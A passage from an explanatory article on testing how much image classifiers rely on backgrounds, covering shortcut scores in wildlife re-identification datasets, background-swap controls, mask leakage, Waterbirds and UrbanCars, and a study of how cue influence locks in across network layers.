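The results for StripeSpotter, a collection of zebra photographs, are the opposite of those for the seals. The model does hardly better than chance without the zebra, and almost as well as before without the background. The bears are a less obvious case, because the shortcut images contain a lot of information about which bear is which, but the model also recognises nearly every bear from the cut-out head. Upadhyay and colleagues stress that a high SSI shows that the dataset contains other clues the model can use without the animal, which does not by itself mean that the model has failed. They are more concerned when a high SSI comes with a low CFR, as it does for the seals.

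On complete images of the seals, DINOv3 beats a version of the wildlife model MegaDescriptor by 46.6% to 36.7%. With only the seal visible, MegaDescriptor leads by 28.3% to 24.4%, a reversal that testing on complete images alone would not have shown.

### What the shortcut indicator leaves open

SSI and the jaguar ratio look alike, but they differ in ways that affect how one should read them.

| | Jaguar ratio (BG/FG) | SSI |
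|---|---|---|
| What replaces the animal | Generated background | A plain colour, which leaves a silhouette hole |
| What the score is divided by | Result for the animal alone | Result for the complete image |
| Correction for chance | No | Yes |
| Retrieval measure | Mean average precision | Share of queries with a correct first result |

Masking out an animal leaves a hole in the shape of its outline, so a high SSI can come from the background, the outline or both. The seals' value of 0.84 therefore doesn't measure how much the water and rocks alone reveal. Upadhyay and colleagues deliberately count the outline as a shortcut for patterned animals. But a conservation group deciding whether to collect photographs from more locations would want to know whether the high score comes from the background or the outline.

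The hole is a more serious problem for whales, because researchers recognise humpbacks partly by the outline of the tail. Upadhyay and colleagues therefore leave the silhouette version out of the calculation, but the background-only version still has a tail-shaped hole. On the humpback dataset, the wildlife model MiewID finds the right whale for 72.1% of these background-only images and MegaDescriptor for 28.4%, although they do about equally well on complete images. MiewID may be matching the water, or it may be using the edge of the tail, which is a legitimate way to identify a whale. Inpainting the tail, as in the jaguar study, would help distinguish these explanations.

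Because SSI divides by the result for the complete image, it can also hide a stronger shortcut. On a dataset of giant pandas, MegaDescriptor identifies the right animal in 67.3% of the shortcut images and MiewID in 52.3%. MegaDescriptor still has the lower SSI (0.68 compared with 0.93) because it does much better on complete images (97.3% compared with 56.1%).

A lower score for the animal alone also doesn't prove that a model relied on the background. On photographs of nyalas, a kind of antelope, MegaDescriptor's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 46.0% when the background was removed. But it identified only 9.5% of the animals from the shortcut images, so it could get little information from the background alone. MiewID's accuracy on the animal alone was still 75.5%, so it is unlikely that poor masks had removed the details needed to identify the animals. The plain background itself may have disrupted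 MegaDescriptor's predictions, or the model may use the background together with the animal, like the network in the earlier example that needed the background to correct for the light.

None of these versions shows the animal against a different background, so they don't measure background reliance directly. A direct test would keep the animal and change the background, with a control like the same-class swaps in ImageNet-9.

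Upadhyay and colleagues tested whether the low scores arose because the model was unfamiliar with cut-outs. They trained MegaDescriptor on 22 of the datasets, showing it the animal alone in 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of cases, and counted the datasets with both a high SSI and a low CFR. There were seven such datasets at 0% and at 25%, four at 50% and three at 75%. The training also helped with hyenas, which were not among the 22 datasets. Unfamiliarity therefore explains some of the poor results, but some datasets dropped out of the count only because their SSI fell, while the model remained bad at recognising the animal alone. For one set of aerial cattle photographs, both CFR and SSI stayed high however many cut-outs the model had seen, so the training hadn't removed the other clues to each cow's identity.

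## How to build a controlled test of background reliance

Unlike the wildlife audits, a direct test of background reliance keeps the object, changes the background and records how the model's output changes. Most of the steps below come from published studies. The steps labelled as inferences follow from those studies' results but are not established procedures.

### Choose the question

Three questions each require different images: whether the background carries a signal, whether a given model uses that signal, and whether the model needs it.

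| Question | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a background signal? | Backgrounds without the object | New backgrounds without the object, and complete photographs |
| Does this model use the background? | None, because the model stays as it is | The same objects on matching and non-matching backgrounds |
| Does this model need the background? | None | The same objects on their own, matching and uninformative backgrounds |

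The test for a signal includes complete photographs because they have no hole that could reveal the class.

When measuring use, experimenters should record the class score as well as the answer. Accuracy alone would miss the reliance of model B in the water bird example. For each object, the effect of the background is

Δ = S(object on background 1) − S(object on background 2).

To test whether a network needs the background, Xiao and colleagues compare its predictions for the complete photograph, the object on a random background and the background alone. The network classifies some photographs correctly only with their own background. The researchers label these "BG Required" if the network also classifies the background alone correctly, and "BG+FG Required" if it doesn't. They use "BG Fools" for harmful backgrounds, where the network is wrong about the complete photograph and the background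 alone but right about the object on a random background.

A random background can also mislead the network. This suggests a stricter count, which would include an object only if the network recognises it on another background of the same class but fails on several uninformative backgrounds.

### Choose the edit

Every way of removing an object or a background leaves something behind or adds something new. The entries on shadows and reflections are inferences.

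| Edit | What may remain | What it may add |
|---|---|---|
| Blank the object along its outline | Outline, size, position, shadow, reflection, missed parts | A patch that looks like some other object |
| Blank a box around the object | Size, proportions, position, shadow or reflection outside the box | A rectangle that also hides some background |
| Enlarge the mask or redraw it | Rough size and position | A bigger hole, with less background left to test |
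| Inpaint the object | Faint outline, shadow, reflection | Invented scenery, or a new copy of the object |
| Swap the background | A rim of the old background, the old lighting | Seams, wrong scale, objects in the new scene |
| Recombine separate layers | Very little, if shadows have their own layer | An artificial look, if the model was trained on ordinary photographs |

In *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?*, Fukuzawa, Hara and colleagues (2025) masked objects in videos both with boxes and with masks that follow the object's outline. They note that a box hides the object's shape but also a little of the background, while an outline mask hides no background but leaves the shape visible. When they masked backgrounds, they chose a new random colour for each video, which prevents a network from adapting to one colour but doesn't hide the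 object's outline.

A mask redrawn independently of the class can still leak the class, because it has to cover the object. Suppose beetles fit into a box 50 pixels wide and buses need 150. If experimenters draw the width at random and discard every image in which the box is too small, each remaining 50-pixel box contains a beetle. A box with the same size and position in every image would leak nothing, but it would have to cover the largest object and might hide most of the background. This is an inference from how mask leakage works.

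Shadows and reflections are easy to forget when masking an object. Blanking out a duck may leave its duck-shaped reflection in the lake, which can lead an inpainting program to draw another duck. The simplest precaution is to include both shadows and reflections in the mask.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, describe a careful way to produce empty backgrounds. They used Spawrious, a set of realistic synthetic pictures of dogs in different environments. For each picture, they enlarged the dog's mask by five pixels and had a generator fill the hole with animal-free scenery, making three versions. They then ran an object detector on each version to look for animals, and kept the one with the lowest detection score only if that score was below 0.20. This guards against the generator drawing a new dog, but a classifier could still respond to traces too faint for the detector.

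Images of things in unusual places need no editing. Fukuzawa and colleagues used Mimetics, a set of 713 videos of actions such as indoor surfing and pantomimed tennis. Masking the backgrounds of the training videos improved the accuracy of one classifier, ActionCLIP, on this set by more than 5%. The Mimetics videos have no seams or holes from editing, but a person pantomiming tennis may also have no ball, so we can't attribute an error to the background alone. Such a set is therefore better as a final check than as the main measurement.

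### Check the edited images

Experimenters should check the images before they see any results, or they may be tempted to discard inconvenient ones. Wang and Lu compared each original with its edited version and applied several checks:

- Outside the edited area, the average pixel may change by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. For objects cut out by a segmentation program, the limit is 3/255, and a five-pixel band around the object doesn't count.
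- For background edits, a separate image model must give the original and edited foregrounds a similarity of at least 0.93.
- People inspect 100 random pairs for each dataset and type of edit. If more than 5% show damage, leftovers or conspicuous seams, the researchers change the settings and inspect again.

They rejected 7.2% of the pairs they built automatically. They took each new background from the same data split (training, validation or test) as the object, and used the same pairs for every model.

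Rueda-Toicen and colleagues assess masks by their solidity, which is the area of the mask divided by the area of the smallest convex shape that contains it. A low value can mean that the mask has broken into pieces, but an intact mask of a jaguar with its legs spread also has low solidity. A low value is therefore a reason to inspect a mask before deciding whether to reject it.

Near-duplicates need a separate check. The jaguar study's filter compared only the cut-out animals. A test of backgrounds should compare the backgrounds too, though this is another inference.

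### Add the controls

To measure how well the shape, size and position of the hole predict the class, experimenters can train a classifier on only the black-and-white masks, with the correct labels, and test it on new masks. Rong and colleagues did this with masks made from saliency maps. Applying the method to object masks in a background test is an inference from their work.

Same-class swaps show how much damage comes from cutting and pasting. Wang and Lu use a similar control, which they call a sham edit. It replaces one water scene with another, so the image is edited in the same way but keeps the same type of background.

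Experimenters can also apply the same edit to an irrelevant region. Wang and Lu did this inside the network, replacing its internal values in regions the same size as the cue, either next to it or at random positions. The equivalent for pixels, again an inference, is to blank a patch of the object's size and shape elsewhere in the photograph. If this changes the output as much as blanking the object does, the hole itself may be causing the change, rather than the loss of the object. The patch could cover an important part of the background, so experimenters should try several positions.

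Two reference models can show whether the test distinguishes a model that relies on backgrounds from one that doesn't. One learns from images whose backgrounds predict the label, and the other from images with random backgrounds. The test should find a large effect for the first model and almost none for the second. Xiao and colleagues trained a network of the second kind, and its accuracy differed by at most 3.8 percentage points across five test sets that all contained the object. It outperformed a normally trained network by 17.3 points when the test backgrounds were random and by 22.3 points when they always came from the wrong class. Models with adjustable reliance, like those built to evaluate SAIA, could show whether the test also detects weaker effects.

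Each object also needs several donor backgrounds, because a single one may be unusually misleading. Experimenters should choose these backgrounds without looking at the model's answers and report how much the results vary across backgrounds.

Finally, the analysis should compare the same objects under both conditions. To compare two methods, Wang and Lu use a paired bootstrap. They draw a random sample from their three training runs, with repeats allowed, and then a random sample of images. They score both methods on the same sample, repeat this many times, and use the range of differences to form an interval. Pictures derived from the same original are sampled together because they aren't independent evidence.

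With three runs, the interval gives only a rough idea of how much training runs differ, because in one ninth of the repetitions the sample consists of the same run three times. A claim about a training method requires multiple runs, but evaluating one finished classifier does not.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A classifier has to recognise ten equally common kinds of object, so guessing gives an accuracy of 10%. Its test set contains 1,000 photographs.

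| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 92% |
| Background swapped within the same class | 84% |
| Background swapped at random | 72% |
| Background only, with a silhouette hole | 38% |
| Background only, with the object inpainted | 17% |
| Mask alone (separate classifier trained on masks) | 24% |

Accuracy falls by 20 points, from 92% on the originals to 72% on the random swaps. Eight of those points are also lost in the same-class swaps, so they come from the editing. The other 12 come from the class of the background and are the background gap. Reporting only the total fall would attribute all 20 points to the background.

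As in ImageNet-9, the 8 points may include some real reliance on backgrounds, and the 12 points need a small correction because some random backgrounds come from the right class. Here one in ten does, so the difference between matching and non-matching backgrounds is 12/0.9, or 13.3 points.

Pairing makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the classifier gets 150 objects right only on the same-class background and 30 right only on the random one. The difference in accuracy is again 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9.5 to 14.5. If the two sets contained different objects, the interval would be about 8.4 to 15.6.

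The background-only results are harder to interpret. The 14-point difference between the silhouette hole (38%) and the mask (24%) is not a reliable measure of the background's contribution, because the two figures come from different classifiers, and the one trained on masks may use the outline much better or worse than the one under test. Both figures also include lucky guesses. After subtracting the 10% expected from guessing, the silhouette hole scores 28 points, the mask 14 and the inpainted background 7. If the effects simply added up, the mask and the inpainted background would total 28 points, but they total only 21.

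Two clues together can raise accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains. Suppose each of four classes has a different combination of hole shape (round or long) and scenery (grass or water). Either clue alone narrows the choice to two classes, so accuracy is 50%. Both together give 100%. Compared with guessing at 25%, each clue alone adds 25 points and the two together add 75. Clues can also overlap. If two of the classes always have a round hole in grass and the other two always have a long hole in water, accuracy is 50% with either clue or both.

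The side effects of blanking and inpainting distort the figures further. The mask carries information about the class, so the 38% does not measure the effect of the background alone. The 17% still suggests that the classifier can get some information from the scenery alone, provided that the inpainting left no traces.

### Waterbirds and UrbanCars as test sets

Two datasets built from separate layers avoid some of these problems. In Waterbirds, birds cut out of photographs appear on land or water scenes from another collection. The task is to tell water birds from land birds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, which leaves only about 240 exceptions to learn from. Each pixel is

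x = A × F + (1 − A) × B,

where F is the bird, B is the background, and A is 1 on the bird, 0 off it and in between at a soft edge. Experimenters can change B and leave everything else as it was.

UrbanCars adds a second shortcut. The task is to tell urban cars from country cars, and each image also contains a background and another object that each tend to go with one kind of car. Each shortcut matches the car in 95% of the 8,000 training images, independently of the other. Both match in 90.25% of the images (0.95²), and neither matches in 0.25%, or about 20 images.

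Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy on these sets. They sort the test images by every combination of label and shortcuts, which gives four groups for Waterbirds and eight for UrbanCars, and report the group with the lowest accuracy. Wang and Lu give these averages for a normally trained ResNet-50 and vision transformer:

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 96.8% | 75.8% |
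| UrbanCars | 94.7% | 47.7% |

Average accuracy hides most of the problem. If all eight UrbanCars groups counted equally and the worst scored 47.7%, the average could be at most 93.5%. The reported average is higher, so it must give more weight to groups that are easier for the network. Worst-group accuracy doesn't measure background reliance alone either, because different groups contain different birds or cars. A paired test avoids this difference by showing the same bird on land and on water.

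Networks trained on these sets have already seen pasted objects, so a swap shouldn't introduce an unfamiliar kind of seam. However, the results apply only to these networks, so they can show that a test works but not how much a classifier trained on ordinary photographs relies on backgrounds.

### Where the background's influence goes inside a network

Wang and Lu used both datasets to study how the influence of a cue spreads through a network, which required versions of each picture with and without the cue. For backgrounds, they kept the foreground and replaced water with land, urban scenes with country scenes, or the reverse. To remove the extra object from UrbanCars, they restored the part of the scene behind it, which exists as a separate layer. As alternatives, they chose the new background regardless of the label or filled the background with a uniform average colour.

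Replacing water with land removes a cue for the right answer and adds evidence for the wrong one. For model C in the water bird example, the swap changes the score by 4, twice as much as neutralising the background would.

Wang and Lu run the network on both versions of a picture. At one layer of the first run, they replace the internal values at the background's positions with those from the second run, then let the network finish. They measure the effect by

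W = [S(original) − S(after replacement)] / [S(original) − S(other background)].

Suppose the score is 5 on water and 2 on land. If the replacement lowers it from 5 to 2.3, W is 2.7/3 = 0.9, and the background's influence can still be removed at that layer. If the score falls only to 4.7, W is 0.1, and the influence has mostly moved to positions that the replacement didn't touch. Wang and Lu call it evidence lock-in when W is at most 0.2 for three layers in a row.

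They also measure locality, the share of the difference between the two runs that lies at the cue's original positions. The table shows how often locality fell before lock-in, how often lock-in occurred, and how far through the network lock-in typically began, on a scale from 0 (the first layer examined) to 1 (the last).

| Dataset and network | Locality fell first | Lock-in | Median depth |
|---|---|---|---|
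| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds, vision transformer | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars, vision transformer | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 |

The paper's subtitle states that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed". Here, "removed" means removed inside the network, after earlier layers have processed the cue. The finding doesn't undermine background swaps made before the network receives the image, because the old background can't influence the answer.

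However, if information about the water has spread to the bird's positions by the late layer that Grad-CAM uses, the saliency map could highlight the bird even though the evidence came from the water. This is an inference that Wang and Lu did not test.

Their percentages need some caution because they cover only pictures in which removing the cue lowered the class score by at least 0.5, about half of those that had passed the quality checks. The percentages also depend on the cut-off for W. Averaged over the two datasets and networks, lock-in occurred in 78.6% of cases with a cut-off of 0.1 and in 94.1% with a cut-off of 0.3. Lock-in began later when the researchers replaced a larger region.

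The method itself may also produce part of the result. A vision transformer usually computes its output from a special class token, which Wang and Lu never replace. After the last layer, replacing the other tokens can't change the output, so W must be zero there.

A ResNet has the opposite problem. Its final step averages over all positions, so W at the last layer is the share of the score change that comes from the replaced positions. If lock-in lasts until that layer, at least 80% of the effect of a new background must come from the few positions that the bird almost entirely fills, which would be a surprisingly large share.

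The controls are somewhat reassuring. Wang and Lu compared backgrounds of the opposite type with backgrounds drawn regardless of the label, using 2,312 pictures. Between the two conditions, the depths at which lock-in began had a rank correlation of 0.79 and a median difference of 0.11. They also report that sham edits and replacements in random regions did not reproduce the pattern, but they show this with representative curves and don't state how large the differences were.

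Wang and Lu turn the finding into a correction method called Evidence Reset. For each image, it chooses a layer before lock-in and replaces the values at the cue's positions with an estimate of what they would be without the cue. Worst-group accuracy rose to 93.8% on Waterbirds and 77.3% on UrbanCars. Using the same layer for every image gave 91.4% and 73.9%. The method needs a mask of the cue for every new image, so it can't find unknown shortcuts.

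In a separate experiment on Waterbirds with exact masks, worst-group accuracy was only 85.4%. The paper also measures how far a corrected prediction remains from the prediction without the cue, as a share of the original distance. By definition, this share should be zero when the cue is removed from the image itself, but the paper reports 0.36 and 0.41 for the two datasets. A different donor background could explain this, but the exact gains are uncertain until someone resolves the discrepancy.

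A test that changes only the scenery can miss a closely related shortcut, such as a boat beside a water bird. In the experiments with two shortcuts, correcting only the background raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 47.7% to 68.1%, and correcting only the extra object raised it to 65.8%. Correcting the background and then the object raised it to 80.1%. After the background correction alone, the object's influence rose slightly, to 1.05 times its original value. Where possible, experimenters should vary both the background and the object and test all four combinations.

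### Compare the saliency maps last

After experimenters measure how much a model relies on backgrounds, they can test whether a saliency map matches that measurement. If they look at the map first, they have nothing to compare it with, and a lake highlighted in the map may influence which backgrounds they test.

The comparison needs several models that rely on the background to different degrees, preferably with the same design, so that differences between the maps don't just reflect the design. For each model, the experimenters measure the background gap, compute maps for the same photographs, and calculate the share of total importance that lies on the background. Here is another invented example, with two saliency methods.

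| Model | Background gap | Background share, method 1 | Background share, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 22% | 48% |
| 2 | 6 points | 30% | 51% |
| 3 | 12 points | 41% | 47% |
| 4 | 20 points | 55% | 50% |

Method 1 puts the models in the right order. Method 2 gives the background about half of the importance in every model, so its map for model 1 would wrongly suggest that the model relies heavily on the background. But with only four models, a random order has a 1 in 24 chance of being correct, so a convincing test needs more models.

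The closest precedent is the series of ten networks that Yang and Kim trained with dogs in more and more kinds of scene. For these networks, Grad-CAM's values followed the measured drops in accuracy. Xiao and colleagues also found that, as expected, saliency maps highlighted more of the object for their network trained on random backgrounds than for a normal network, but they show maps for only two photographs.

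A method that ranks models correctly can still be wrong about an individual photograph. To check this, experimenters can use one model and compare the background's share of each photograph's map with Δ, the change in the class score when that photograph's background changes. Class scores may be on different scales in different models, so comparisons between models should use the background gap instead.
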